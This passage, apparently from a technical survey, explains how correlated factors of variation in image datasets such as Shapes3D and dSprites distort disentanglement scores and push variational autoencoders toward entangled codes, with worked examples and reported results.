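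Withholding combinations of factor values correlates the factors. For example, removing the small red objects from an even mix of two sizes and two colours leaves three equally common combinations. Size and colour then have a correlation coefficient of 0.5 in absolute value, and two thirds of the objects are large. Removing only this combination while keeping each size and colour in half of the images is impossible. If no small object is red, all the red objects are large, and since red objects and large objects would each make up half of the images, no large object could be blue and size and colour would be perfectly correlated.

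### Rare and missing combinations

The support of a dataset is *factorised* if it contains every combination of the values that the individual factors take. Roth and colleagues write this as

$$\mathcal{S}(p(c_1,\dots,c_k)) = \mathcal{S}(p(c_1)) \times \dots \times \mathcal{S}(p(c_k)),$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is the support. Independent factors always have factorised support, and correlated factors can have it too. In their example, cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand, but a cow on sand is possible.

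A model that learns from concept labels has some evidence against a shortcut when the combinations that break it are rare, as in the 45/5 mix of size and colour, but none when they are missing, as in the 50/0 mix. Researchers can strengthen the evidence from rare combinations by adding more images or by giving those combinations more weight during training. Neither method helps when the combinations are missing, and the model then learns the true rule only if something about its architecture or training favours that rule.

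Autoencoders get no labels, and a full support is not enough for them to disentangle correlated factors. Träuble and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a variational autoencoder with an independent prior can match the data perfectly only if its code is entangled. Roth and colleagues responded by training codes to have a factorised support instead of independent dimensions. They require a factorised support only for pairs of dimensions, because a finite dataset can't contain every combination of many factors.

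Whether a combination is rare or missing also depends on the number of training images. A combination with probability $q$ has a probability of about $e^{-qN}$ of never appearing in $N$ random draws. In Shapes3D with σ = 0.2, the largest object at the first orientation has a probability of about 8 in 100 million. Leemann and colleagues trained for 300,000 steps with 64 images per step, or 19.2 million draws. In such a run, this combination would appear once or twice on average, and in about one run in five it would never appear. Träuble and colleagues treat such combinations as having zero probability.

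Roth and colleagues used values of σ as low as 0.1. At that setting, on a ten-by-ten grid of values, such as floor colour against wall colour, the 20 pairs whose values are at least six steps apart would almost certainly never appear in a training run of 19.2 million draws. The formula gives these pairs non-zero probability, so the support is factorised in theory, but the training data cover only four fifths of it. The results at this setting therefore also test how well the method works when its assumption of factorised support fails in practice.

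### Which variables are correlated

The same method of correlating factors can create different problems, depending on which factors have concept labels. If both correlated factors have labels, as in the dSprites task, the model may use one concept to predict the other. Testers can detect this by comparing the model's predictions for the two concepts on images where only one is present.

A correlation between a concept and an unlabelled factor is harder to notice because it does not appear in a table of concept correlations. Leemann and colleagues trained a classifier on Shapes3D whose classes depend on object colour, wall colour, shape and orientation. They correlated floor colour, which the class rule ignores, with another colour (wall colour according to the main text, object colour according to the appendix).

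Some unlabelled factors affect the class label. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) treats these separately from factors that are irrelevant to the task. For its MPI3D task, it filters the images so that each combination of concepts and task-related unlabelled factors belongs to only one class. Removing images can also correlate factors that were independent in the full grid.

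Concepts are normally correlated with the label, since otherwise they would be of little use for predicting it. This makes it hard to tell whether a model's concept score reflects the concept or the label. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) uses simple images in which the researchers set how strongly a visual feature, such as a red or a green rectangle, is correlated with the label. In one set, which contained striped and solid rectangles, the researchers expected the method to rank "striped" and "solid" as the most important concepts, but it ranked "bars" and "cube" highest. All the shapes in that set were rectangular, which explains "cube".

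### What a comparison should hold fixed

A researcher can attribute a change in a model's behaviour to correlation only if other properties of the data stay the same. A smaller dataset has fewer examples of every class and concept. Changing how common a class or concept is alters both how easy that class or concept is to learn and how well a constant guess scores. If the test images change along with the training images, the score can rise or fall even if the model stays the same.

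| Recipe | Missing combinations? | Number of images | Frequency of each value | Class balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal resampling | At small σ, in practice | Same number of draws, fewer distinct images | Shifts towards the middle | No classes in the autoencoder studies |
| Thresholded Gaussians | Only at ρ = 1 | Fixed | Fixed at one half | Fixed for the majority label |
| Random halves of values | Yes | Fixed by thinning | Depends on λ and the draw | Can change |
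| Shared scenes | Only at $r = 1$ | Fixed | Balanced by design | No classes, only concepts |
| Background tied to class | Yes | Fixed | Changes for the background | Fixed |
| Withheld combinations | Yes | Reported as fixed | Usually changes | No separate class label |

The thresholded Gaussians and the shared scenes come closest to changing only the correlation, but in a dataset of fixed size, a stronger correlation also means fewer images that break the pairing. Heidemann and colleagues addressed this by also varying the amount of training data. At a coefficient of 0.89, a subset of 2,000 images contains about 110 that break the pairing, roughly as many as the full set of 10,000 would contain at 0.978.

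*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) uses images of robots that vary in seven two-valued parts, ten foot shapes and six hand shapes, which gives 7,680 possible robots. Researchers directly set the probability that each robot appears, and they separately set how its parts determine its class. They can therefore balance the classes, make a concept rare or withhold one foot shape without changing the class rule. Making a concept rare changes only how common it is, so an experiment on correlation should vary rarity and correlation separately.

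### The uncorrelated test set

One uncorrelated test set should serve for every strength of correlation in training. Leemann and colleagues trained their models and fitted their corrections on correlated images, then computed disentanglement scores on samples from the full grid of factor combinations, partly because it was unclear which scores are reliable on correlated data.

Diagonal resampling makes middle sizes more common in training, so a test set drawn uniformly from the full grid differs from the training set in two ways. Its factors are independent, and extreme sizes are more frequent. To isolate the effect of correlation, the tester can instead draw each factor independently with the same frequencies as in training. Unlabelled factors such as floor colour also need to be drawn independently, or the model can still use them as shortcuts on the test.

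The test images should also be new to the model. Shapes3D has only one image per combination, so a test on the full grid includes images near the diagonal that the model may have seen many times in training, while images far from it are new. Low accuracy far from the diagonal could then be due to unfamiliar images as well as a learned shortcut. Researchers can avoid this by setting test images aside before they resample. They also shouldn't use the uncorrelated test set to choose a model's settings, because someone with only correlated data wouldn't have that information. Camposampiero and colleagues chose their models on a held-out tenth of the training data.

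When researchers cannot generate an uncorrelated test set, a correlated one can partly replace it if it includes every combination of the concepts. Heidemann and colleagues compare accuracy on images that contain both concepts or neither with accuracy on images that contain only one. If the ring detector from the two-concept example were used to detect the ball, it would score 100% on the first group and 0% on the second. The average is 50%, which is the accuracy it would have on an uncorrelated test set. This estimate is imprecise because few of the test images contain only one concept. Among 1,000 test images with a correlation coefficient of 0.89, only about 55 do, and the 95% margin of error on accuracy for that group can be as large as 13 percentage points.

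### Strengths on different scales

Papers describe correlations using σ, δ, λ, $c$ or a correlation coefficient, and these values can't be compared directly. Correlations get stronger as σ falls or δ rises. A σ of 0.2 gives a correlation coefficient of about 0.81 between size and orientation in Shapes3D, while a latent correlation of 0.7 gives a coefficient of only 0.49 between thresholded concepts. A λ of 1 doesn't correspond to any single coefficient, and $c$ measures how similar the test data is to the training data, not how strongly the factors are correlated.

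Even two correlation coefficients may not be comparable if the concepts differ in how common they are. Suppose half of all images show a ring, a tenth show a ball, and the ball never appears without the ring. The coefficient is only 0.33, although one combination is missing. In the table of sizes and colours near the start, the dataset with a coefficient of 0.8 contains every combination. A reader who saw only the coefficients would expect the dataset with the missing combination to be easier. Publishing the frequency of every combination of the correlated variables would prevent this mistake.

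## Disentanglement scores and how correlation distorts them

A disentanglement score measures how closely the dimensions of a representation match the factors behind the images. To compute one, a tester encodes a sample of images and compares the values in each dimension with the stored factor values. Most scores run from 0 to 1, but they measure different properties. A representation is *modular* if each dimension encodes at most one factor, *compact* if only one dimension encodes each factor, and *explicit* if a simple predictor can recover the factors from all the dimensions together. For example, a representation whose only dimension takes four values, one for each combination of two sizes and two colours, is compact but not modular. Such differences help explain why common scores often disagree, as Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke argued in *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019).

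### How the main scores work

The *FactorVAE score* comes from the 2018 work that introduced the autoencoder of the same name. The tester holds one factor still at a time and looks for the dimension that stays still with it:

1. Choose a factor, fix its value, and draw a batch of images in which the other factors vary.
2. Encode the batch and divide each dimension's variance by its variance over the whole dataset.
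3. Record the dimension with the smallest result, together with the fixed factor.
4. After many batches, assign each dimension to the factor it appears with most often.
5. On new batches, count how often the dimension with the smallest result belongs to the fixed factor. This share is the score.

The score can miss partial entanglement because it depends only on which dimension has the smallest variance. Suppose $c_1$ and $c_2$ are independent factors with equal variance, and the representation is $z_1 = c_1$ and $z_2 = c_2 + 0.5c_1$. With $c_2$ fixed, $z_1$ keeps all of its variance and $z_2$ keeps 20%, so the tester assigns $z_2$ to $c_2$. The score is 1, even though $z_2$ encodes both factors.

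The *mutual information gap* (MIG) uses entropy $H(c)$, the uncertainty about a factor in bits, and mutual information $I(c; z)$, the amount by which knowing a dimension reduces that uncertainty. For $K$ factors,

$$\text{MIG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{I(c_i; z_{(1)}) - I(c_i; z_{(2)})}{H(c_i)},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(2)}$ are the two dimensions that carry the most information about $c_i$. A large gap means that one dimension is much more informative about the factor than any other. MIG therefore measures compactness, and it gives the four-valued dimension described above a perfect score.

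*SAP* (separated attribute predictability) also uses a gap, but between accuracies. For each factor, the tester trains a simple classifier on each dimension separately, subtracts the second-best accuracy from the best, and averages the differences over the factors. If a factor has two equally common values, guessing is right half the time, so even a perfect representation scores only 0.5 on that factor.

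*DCI* stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, which correspond to modularity, compactness and explicitness. The tester trains a predictor for each factor on all the dimensions at once and records how much it relies on each dimension. These importances form a matrix $R$, with a row for each dimension and a column for each factor. The disentanglement score is

$$D = \sum_j w_j D_j, \qquad D_j = 1 - \frac{H(p_j)}{\log K},$$

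where $p_j$ is row $j$ divided by its sum and $w_j$ is that row's share of all the importance in the matrix. $D_j$ is 1 if a dimension matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The table works through an example with three factors.

| Dimension | Size | Orientation | Colour | Weight $w_j$ | $D_j$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1$ | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| $z_2$ | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.66 |
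| $z_3$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |

The first row sums to 1.2, so $p_1$ is (0.75, 0.25, 0). Its entropy is 0.81 bits, and the maximum for three factors is 1.58 bits, which gives $D_1 = 1 - 0.81/1.58 = 0.49$. The weighted sum over the rows is $D = 0.70$. Completeness applies the same calculation to the columns and gives 0.72. Informativeness is the predictors' average accuracy, which the matrix does not contain.

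Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023), in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, proposed *InfoMEC* partly because DCI scores from decision trees depend heavily on settings such as the depth of the trees. They fill a matrix with normalised mutual information, $N_{ij} = I(c_i; z_j)/H(c_i)$, which needs no trained predictor. After dropping inactive dimensions, which leaves $d$ of them, they compute

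$$\text{InfoM} = \left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j}\frac{\max_i N_{ij}}{\sum_i N_{ij}} - \frac{1}{K}\right)\Big/\left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right).$$

The fraction is the share of a dimension's information that concerns its main factor, and the rest of the formula rescales the average to between 0 and 1. Hsu and colleagues preferred this share to a gap because a gap ignores every value below the top two. InfoC measures compactness by swapping the roles of factors and dimensions. InfoE measures explicitness, or how well a linear model predicts each factor from all the dimensions.

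### The same representation on correlated and independent images

In the 45/5 mix of size and colour, the two factors agree (large and red, or small and blue) in 90% of the images. Each factor has an entropy of 1 bit, and knowing the colour leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the size. Each factor therefore carries $1 - 0.469 = 0.531$ bits of information about the other.

A perfect representation has one dimension that copies size and another that copies colour. The size dimension carries 1 bit about size, but the colour dimension also carries 0.531 bits about size, because the factors themselves are correlated. The gap is 0.469 for size and, by symmetry, for colour, so the MIG is 0.469 instead of 1, even though nothing is wrong with the encoder. If the tester scores the same encoder on images in which the factors vary independently, the colour dimension carries no information about size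 and the MIG is 1.

The table compares this perfect copy with a faulty representation that has one dimension for colour and a second that never changes. All the values follow from the definitions, with linear regression as the predictor for DCI.

| Score | Perfect copy, correlated | Perfect copy, independent | Colour only, correlated | Colour only, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE score | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
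| MIG | 0.469 | 1 | 0.766 | 0.5 |
| SAP | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| DCI disentanglement | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| InfoM | 0.306 | 1 | 0.306 | 1 |

On correlated images, MIG and SAP rank the colour-only representation above the perfect one. The colour dimension gets credit for predicting size, and the colour-only representation has no size dimension to narrow the gap between the best and second-best predictors. InfoM gives the two representations the same score.

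When scored on independent images, MIG and SAP rank the representations correctly, but InfoM and DCI disentanglement give the colour-only representation a perfect score. Neither penalises a missing factor, so a tester also needs InfoE or DCI informativeness, both of which fall to 0.5 here. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) proved the general result for DCI disentanglement, which ignores a missing factor because a factor that no dimension predicts has almost no importance in the matrix and drops out of the weighted average. They report a perfect disentanglement score even with nine of ten factors missing, although one of their figure captions describes a steady decline. The predictor may explain the difference, since importances from tree ensembles usually add up to 1 for every factor, so a missing factor still spreads importance over the dimensions.

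Joshi and colleagues argue that a score should depend only on the encoder, not on how strongly the factors are correlated. To test whether scores meet this standard, they wrote encoders by hand, so that no result could be due to poor training. Correlation can also make an entangled encoder look better, as they show with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which pairs each factor with one dimension and averages the absolute correlations of the pairs. If each of two dimensions contains its own factor plus half of the other, its correlation with its own factor is 0.89 when the factors are independent, but their formula gives 0.98 when the factors have a correlation of 0.8. MCC was the most common score in their review of 62 papers on related methods, used in 25 of them.

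For correlated factors they recommend $R^2$, the share of a factor's variance that a predictor recovers from all the dimensions. It is stable because it does not measure separation. An encoder that mixes every factor into every dimension still gets a perfect $R^2$ if a linear model can undo the mixing.

### One entangled pair among several factors

Even on images whose factors are independent, an average over all factors can hide entanglement between the two factors of interest. Suppose a representation of the six factors in Shapes3D is perfect except that two dimensions each depend equally on size and orientation. Those two dimensions each have $D_j = 1 - \log 2/\log 6 = 0.61$ and the other four have 1, so the disentanglement score is 0.87. If the tester scores only size and orientation, the result is 0.

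Träuble and colleagues found this problem in their autoencoders, whose standard scores showed no clear trend with the strength of the correlation, whether they used correlated or uncorrelated images for scoring. When they scored only the two correlated factors, DCI varied with the strength of the correlation, but the other scores showed a weak trend or none.

Later work still reports average scores. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) trained models on Shapes3D with one to three correlated pairs of factors. The DCI score was 0.84 with independent factors and about 0.80 in each correlated setting, which the paper describes as a slight drop. The paper gives the correlation as "0.1", which is the σ of the diagonal recipe, where a value of 0.1 means a very strong correlation. Completely entangling one pair would lower an otherwise perfect score by only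 0.13, and the scores for independent factors varied by about 0.1 across three training runs. The averages therefore can't show whether the correlated factors stayed separate.

The *pairwise entanglement score* of Träuble and colleagues gives each pair of factors its own number. It starts from the importance matrix, which they computed with gradient-boosted trees:

1. Draw a graph with a node for each factor and each dimension, and connect every factor to every dimension with a line whose weight is the importance.
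2. Set a high threshold and delete all lines below it.
3. Lower the threshold until a path connects the two factors. The threshold at that point is their score.

In the three-factor matrix above, size connects to $z_1$ at 0.9 and orientation connects to $z_2$ at 0.7. Orientation also connects to $z_1$ at 0.3, which joins it to size, so this pair scores 0.3. Colour shares no dimension with either factor, so it scores 0 with each. Size and orientation would score 0.5 if two dimensions depended equally on both, and 1 if one dimension alone encoded both.

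A path can also run through a third factor. If another dimension encoded both orientation and colour, size and colour would get a positive score without sharing a dimension. Träuble and colleagues also computed a version from mutual information, which has the same weakness as MIG on correlated images. When the representation copies size and colour perfectly, each factor shares 0.531 bits with the other's dimension, so the pair scores 0.531 instead of 0. In trained models, strongly correlated pairs had higher scores than typical pairs, so the measure detects entanglement that the averages miss.

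Gupta and colleagues instead computed InfoMEC for pairs of factors, scoring their dSprites β-VAE on images in which only two factors vary and the other three stay fixed. On the full dataset, the same model had an InfoM of 0.82 and an InfoC of 0.88.

| Factors that vary | Images | InfoM | InfoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 737,280 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Horizontal and vertical position | 1,024 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
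| Size and shape | 18 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Size and orientation | 240 | 0.84 | undefined |
| Orientation and shape | 120 | 0.47 | 0.15 |

InfoM is highest for size and orientation, where the model encodes only size. As in the colour-only case, the score is high because the one active dimension mostly encodes one factor. InfoC is undefined here because calculating it with one active dimension requires dividing by zero. The factors in dSprites are independent, so correlation did not cause any of these failures. A study of correlated factors therefore needs results for the same pairs from a model trained on independent factors as a baseline.

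The exact values are unreliable because there are so few images, and small samples inflate mutual information. Gupta and colleagues therefore interpret only the overall pattern. For size and shape, InfoM falls from 0.24 to 0.02 when they sort each dimension's values into 50 bins instead of 10. With 18 images and 50 bins, most images can end up in a bin of their own, and then every dimension seems to determine every factor. They describe the two positions as an exception to the general drop in InfoM, but they report a fall from 0.82 to 0.67. Keeping all the images and restricting the matrix to two factors would avoid the small samples, but variation in the other factors would then act as noise.

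### Scores for dependent factors

*Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* pointed out in 2019 that when one factor is informative about another, even a dimension equal to the first factor violates modularity as measured by mutual information. It proposed two properties that dependence between factors does not affect. Consistency requires that fixing a dimension keeps its factor constant, and restrictiveness requires that changing the dimension changes no other factor.

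Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, kept mutual information but changed the comparison. A dimension that encodes a banana's shape also says something about its colour, because bananas are usually yellow. This is harmless if the dimension says nothing more about the colour once the shape is known. They call $z_j$ *minimal* for factor $c_i$ if $I(z_j; x \mid c_i) = 0$, meaning that nothing else in the image $x$ affects the dimension once the factor is known. It is *sufficient* if $I(c_i; x \mid z_j) = 0$, meaning that it contains everything the image reveals about the factor. The corresponding scores are

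$$m_{ij} = \frac{I(z_j; c_i)}{I(z_j; x)}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{I(c_i; z_j)}{I(c_i; x)}.$$

Overall minimality averages each dimension's score for its best factor, and overall sufficiency averages each factor's score for its best dimension. In practice, Almudévar and Ortega sort continuous values into bins, which makes the denominators $H(z_j)$ and $H(c_i)$. The perfect copy of size and colour gets 1 on both scores at any correlation.

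Minimality also falls if a dimension encodes something other than the listed factors, such as the individual toy in SmallNORB. When Almudévar and Ortega added unrelated noise to hand-built representations, minimality was the only score in their comparison that fell.

They tested dependence with four hand-built factors, each taking five values. One parameter set how much the factors had in common, and another set how much the representation mixed them. They wanted a score to be 1 for every perfect representation and, for a given amount of mixing, to rise as the factors became more dependent. Only minimality and sufficiency met both requirements. DCI's disentanglement and completeness barely changed with dependence. At the strongest dependence, the FactorVAE score, MIG and SAP stayed below their maximum. But at that setting their formula for the factors makes all four identical, so fixing one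 fixes the rest and no test can distinguish the dimensions. Träuble and colleagues note that an exact copy of correlated factors gets a perfect FactorVAE score. The two FactorVAE results are compatible because in correlated data one factor usually doesn't completely determine another.

Almudévar and Ortega also compared 36 trained encoders on each of three datasets. Sufficiency predicted how accurately a classifier trained on 1,000 examples could recover factors from a single dimension, and dependence between the factors did not weaken this relationship as it did for other scores. This result nearly follows from the definition of sufficiency, which measures how much the best single dimension reveals about a factor. Minimality had a consistently positive relationship with a score that measures whether a dimension stays the same when other factors change. This is better evidence because that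 score measures the effect of changing factors, not just how they occur together.

Requiring a score to rise with dependence contradicts Joshi and colleagues, who want it to stay the same. The right choice depends on the purpose. A rise makes sense for describing what a dimension reveals within one dataset, because a dimension that mixes two nearly identical factors mostly carries information about either one. For finding shortcuts, a rise is a drawback. The sufficiency of the colour-only representation is 0.5 on independent images, 0.766 on the 45/5 mix and 1 when size and colour always agree. Its one active dimension has a minimality of 1 throughout. Under perfect correlation, a model that has learned nothing about size gets the maximum on both scores, so these scores also need uncorrelated test images.

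Another weakness is that minimality tends to fall as the number of bins grows. Finer bins raise the entropy of a continuous dimension, but the information that dimension carries about a factor can't exceed the factor's own entropy. Almudévar and Ortega found that the number of bins had little effect in their hand-built test, where a perfect dimension takes only five values. But autoencoder codes are continuous, and Hsu and colleagues found that mutual information estimates for such codes were very sensitive to the choice of bins. They used a nearest-neighbour estimator instead.

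T-MEX, a 2025 score, uses conditional independence tests. Joshi and colleagues found that it was only partly stable when factors were correlated and did not correctly reflect missing factors. For concept predictions, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues built impurity scores that use the dependence among the true concepts as the baseline.

### What to report with a score

A score is hard to interpret without knowing the distribution of the images it was computed on, so reporting it for both the correlated mix and an uncorrelated test set is more informative than reporting either alone. The MIG of the perfect copy rises from 0.469 on the correlated mix to 1 on images with independent factors, while the MIG of the colour-only representation falls from 0.766 to 0.5. A fall like this suggests that the correlation was supplying information that the encoder had not extracted.

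A paper can report scores for every pair of factors in little space, since five factors have ten pairs and six have fifteen. At a minimum, it should give the score for the correlated pair next to the median of the others, as Träuble and colleagues do. If the pairwise samples are small, it should also give the score of random codes with the same number of dimensions and images, a baseline that Joshi and colleagues recommend for every score. In their tests, pure noise got an MCC of 0.83 with half as many dimensions as images. The size-and-shape subset of dSprites has a slightly higher ratio of dimensions to images, with ten dimensions and 18 images.

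The predictor and its settings can change both a model's score and its ranking. Joshi and colleagues consider a representation that copies two factors exactly, where the second factor is the cube of the first. Boosted trees can predict either factor from either dimension, so they spread the importance across both and lower the DCI score. Linear regression gives the full score because each factor is an exact linear function of its own dimension. For one of Gupta and colleagues' models, InfoE was 0.79 when a linear regression predicted hue and size and 0.95 when a linear classifier did, probably because hue is cyclic and a linear function can't fit it well. In Hsu and colleagues' results on Shapes3D, the β-TCVAE is slightly ahead of the β-VAE by InfoM (0.61 to 0.59) but well behind by DCI disentanglement (0.46 to 0.61).

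DCI is still used, and its variants make these details more important. Barami, Berman and colleagues (2025) apply it to groups of dimensions in *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic*, so that one factor can occupy several dimensions. Their scores therefore also depend on the grouping. *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning* (2026) gives the details needed to reproduce a DCI score. It specifies absolute Lasso coefficients (from a linear regression that pushes small coefficients to zero) for samples and ordinary least-squares coefficients for exact calculations, and it states which dimensions the score includes.

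## Autoencoders trained on correlated factors

A variational autoencoder has a prior in which the dimensions of the code are independent. If the factors in the training images are also independent, a code with one dimension per factor can match that prior exactly. If the factors are correlated, the dimensions of such a code are correlated too. Only a code that mixes the factors can then match the prior, so the training objective discourages disentanglement.

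### Why an independent prior favours mixing

Suppose that size $c_1$ and orientation $c_2$ are Gaussian, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and that their correlation coefficient is 0.8. Their sum has a variance of 3.6 and their difference a variance of 0.4. Dividing each by its standard deviation gives the code

$$z_1 = \frac{c_1 + c_2}{\sqrt{3.6}}, \qquad z_2 = \frac{c_1 - c_2}{\sqrt{0.4}}.$$

The two dimensions have variance 1 and are uncorrelated, which for jointly Gaussian variables means they are independent. The code therefore matches the standard Gaussian prior exactly, even though each dimension depends on both factors.

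The disentangled code, $z_1 = c_1$ and $z_2 = c_2$, does not match the prior, because its dimensions have a correlation of 0.8. A model with this code gives the images an average log-likelihood that is lower by the mutual information between the factors, $-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1 - 0.8^2) = 0.51$ nats (about 0.74 bits). Rescaling the dimensions separately cannot reduce this gap. When the model generates images by drawing the dimensions independently, it produces objects with $c_1 = 2$ and $c_2 = -2$ about five million times as often as they occur in the data.

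Half a nat is small compared with the reconstruction term, which in Shapes3D sums the errors over 12,288 pixel values. But the mixed and separated codes carry the same information, so an ideal decoder reconstructs the images equally well from either. The match with the prior can then determine which code has the lower loss.

Besides the sum and difference, the code $z_1 = c_1$ and $z_2 = (c_2 - 0.8c_1)/0.6$ also fits the prior. Its first dimension is size alone, and its second is the part of orientation that size does not predict. So under this prior at least one dimension must mix the factors, but not necessarily both.

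Träuble and colleagues proved a general version of this, their Proposition 1. It has three assumptions:

- The prior over codes is fixed and is a product of one distribution per dimension.
- The distribution of the true factors is not such a product.
- Some smooth, invertible function $f^*$ with a smooth inverse turns the distribution of the factors into the prior.

Under these assumptions, a model can reach the best possible likelihood with an entangled code but not with a disentangled one. A code is disentangled here if the matrix of its derivatives with respect to the factors is diagonal, after reordering the dimensions if necessary.

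The proof covers models that first turn a code into factor values and then render them correctly. Each model implies a distribution $p_\theta(c)$ over the factors, and its shortfall in log-likelihood is $D_{KL}(p^*(c)\,\|\,p_\theta(c))$, where $p^*(c)$ is the true distribution. If each dimension of the code depends on only one factor, $p_\theta(c)$ is a product. Because $p^*(c)$ is not a product, the divergence is then above zero. The function $f^*$ reduces the divergence to zero, so it must mix the factors.

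The theorem of Locatello and colleagues leaves the separated code and its rotations equally good when the factors are independent, but Proposition 1 makes the separated code strictly worse when they are correlated. Proposition 1 describes the best possible model, and training may produce a different one because an autoencoder maximises only a lower bound on the likelihood and has a particular architecture. The proof also assumes that the factors are continuous and that each image determines its factors. The proposition applies only approximately to these datasets, because their factors take values on a grid and a square in dSprites looks almost the same at several orientations.

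### How entangled the trained models became

Träuble and colleagues trained 4,260 autoencoders to test whether existing methods overcome this bias. They trained 2,880 of these on single images without labels, using six methods: the β-VAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE, AnnealedVAE (which relaxes a limit on the code's capacity during training) and two versions of DIP-VAE (which pushes the covariance of the codes towards that of the prior). They ran each method with six settings and five random seeds, giving 180 models for each combination of dataset and correlation strength. All the models had ten-dimensional codes.

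The table gives the mean pairwise entanglement score of the correlated factors. The value in brackets is the median for the other pairs in the same models. A smaller σ means a stronger correlation.

| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D, size and orientation | 0.38 (0.09) | 0.26 (0.09) | 0.13 (0.09) | 0.08 (0.08) |
| Shapes3D, object colour and size | 0.29 (0.07) | 0.28 (0.07) | – | – |
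| Shapes3D, object colour and orientation | 0.25 (0.10) | 0.23 (0.09) | – | – |
| dSprites, orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 (0.13) | 0.16 (0.13) | 0.14 (0.13) | 0.11 (0.13) |
| MPI3D, two arm positions | 0.20 (0.16) | 0.19 (0.16) | 0.17 (0.15) | 0.16 (0.15) |

On Shapes3D, the score for size and orientation rose from 0.08 to 0.38, while the other pairs barely changed. The effect had almost disappeared at σ = 0.7. This fits the Gaussian calculation, in which the penalty for separating the factors falls quickly as the correlation weakens. For Gaussian factors with the three settings' correlation coefficients (0.81, 0.45 and 0.19), the penalty would be 0.53, 0.11 and 0.02 nats.

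The results for individual methods support the same explanation. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, the two methods that penalise dependence between dimensions, had the lowest scores for size and orientation when the factors were independent (0.03 and 0.05) and the highest at σ = 0.2 (0.48 and 0.41). Penalising dependence can therefore do harm when the factors are correlated, even if it helps when they are independent.

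The increase was only 0.06 on dSprites and 0.04 on MPI3D. One likely reason is that models trained on these datasets separate the factors less well even without correlation. In later tests by Roth and colleagues, a β-VAE trained on independent factors had a DCI disentanglement score of 0.71 on Shapes3D but only 0.32 on dSprites and 0.26 on MPI3D. The dSprites pair also includes orientation, which the autoencoders may hardly encode. Gupta and colleagues found this with their own autoencoders. When Roth and colleagues correlated the two positions instead, with σ = 0.1, the β-VAE's score on dSprites fell to 0.10. The small effect in the table is therefore weak evidence that dSprites models are robust to correlation.

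Träuble and colleagues also examined the images a model generates when one dimension of its code changes. With strong correlations on Shapes3D, two dimensions typically encoded both factors. In this sum-and-difference code, changing one dimension moved the object along the ridge of common combinations, with size and orientation rising together, and changing the other moved it across the ridge. The prior alone does not explain why models learn this code rather than one of its rotations, which fit equally well. Rolinek, Zietlow and Martius showed in 2019 that variational autoencoders tend to align their dimensions with the main directions of variation in the data, which may be the reason.

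### Reconstructing unseen combinations

An entangled code might still work for combinations of factors that training never covered. Träuble and colleagues tested this on the Shapes3D model with the best DCI score at σ = 0.2. They chose six combinations of size and orientation that were far from the ridge and had almost no chance of appearing in training. The model reconstructed all six recognisably.

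This required extrapolation. In the Gaussian example, an object with $c_1 = 2$ and $c_2 = -2$ has a difference coordinate of 6.3, or 6.3 standard deviations from the centre of the prior. In the trained model, the codes of common combinations formed a tilted grid, with lines of constant object size crossing lines of constant orientation. The codes of unseen combinations fell roughly where those lines would continue. Four more models, trained with object colour as one of the correlated factors, behaved similarly.

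The test was qualitative and used the best models, so it doesn't show how often extrapolation succeeds. But it shows that an entangled model can keep the information about both factors while encoding it along the wrong axes. This is still a failure for anyone who reads the dimensions one at a time, as most interpretability work does.

### Correcting a model with a few labels

If the factors are only rotated and rescaled, a small labelled sample should be enough to rotate them back. Träuble and colleagues first used the labels to find the two dimensions that matter most for the correlated factors. They then fitted a linear regression from these dimensions to the factors and replaced the dimensions with its predictions.

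With 100 labels, about 0.02% of Shapes3D, the entanglement score for size and orientation fell from 0.38 to 0.17. With 1,000 or 10,000 labels, it fell to 0.15, still above the 0.08 for models trained on independent factors. At σ = 0.4, the score fell from 0.26 to 0.10 with 100 labels.

The correction fails when the two factors are spread over more than two dimensions, or when a factor has no natural order, as with colour. For these cases, Träuble and colleagues replaced the regression with a small neural network that used 1,000 labels. The score fell from 0.30 to 0.16 for colour and size, but only from 0.25 to 0.20 for colour and orientation. For size and orientation, the network did worse than the regression, scoring 0.26 with ten times as many labels. The network's labelled images came from a distribution in which the factors were independent. Someone with only correlated data would first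 have to find or make images of the rare combinations, and would also need to know which factors to correct.

### Training on pairs that differ in one factor

The other 1,380 models learned from pairs of images that differed in exactly one factor, with no label for which one. They used Ada-GVAE, a 2020 method that compares the encoder's outputs for the two images dimension by dimension. Ada-GVAE treats the dimension that differs most as the one that changed, and replaces all the other dimensions with an average of the two outputs. The decoder then has to reconstruct both images from codes that differ in a single dimension.

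A mixed code makes this impossible. In the Gaussian example, raising the size by 1 without changing the orientation changes the sum coordinate by 0.53 and the difference coordinate by 1.58. The method keeps the larger change and removes the smaller one by averaging, so neither reconstruction is right. A code with a separate size dimension loses no information. The prior still favours mixing by about half a nat, but mixing now increases the reconstruction error.

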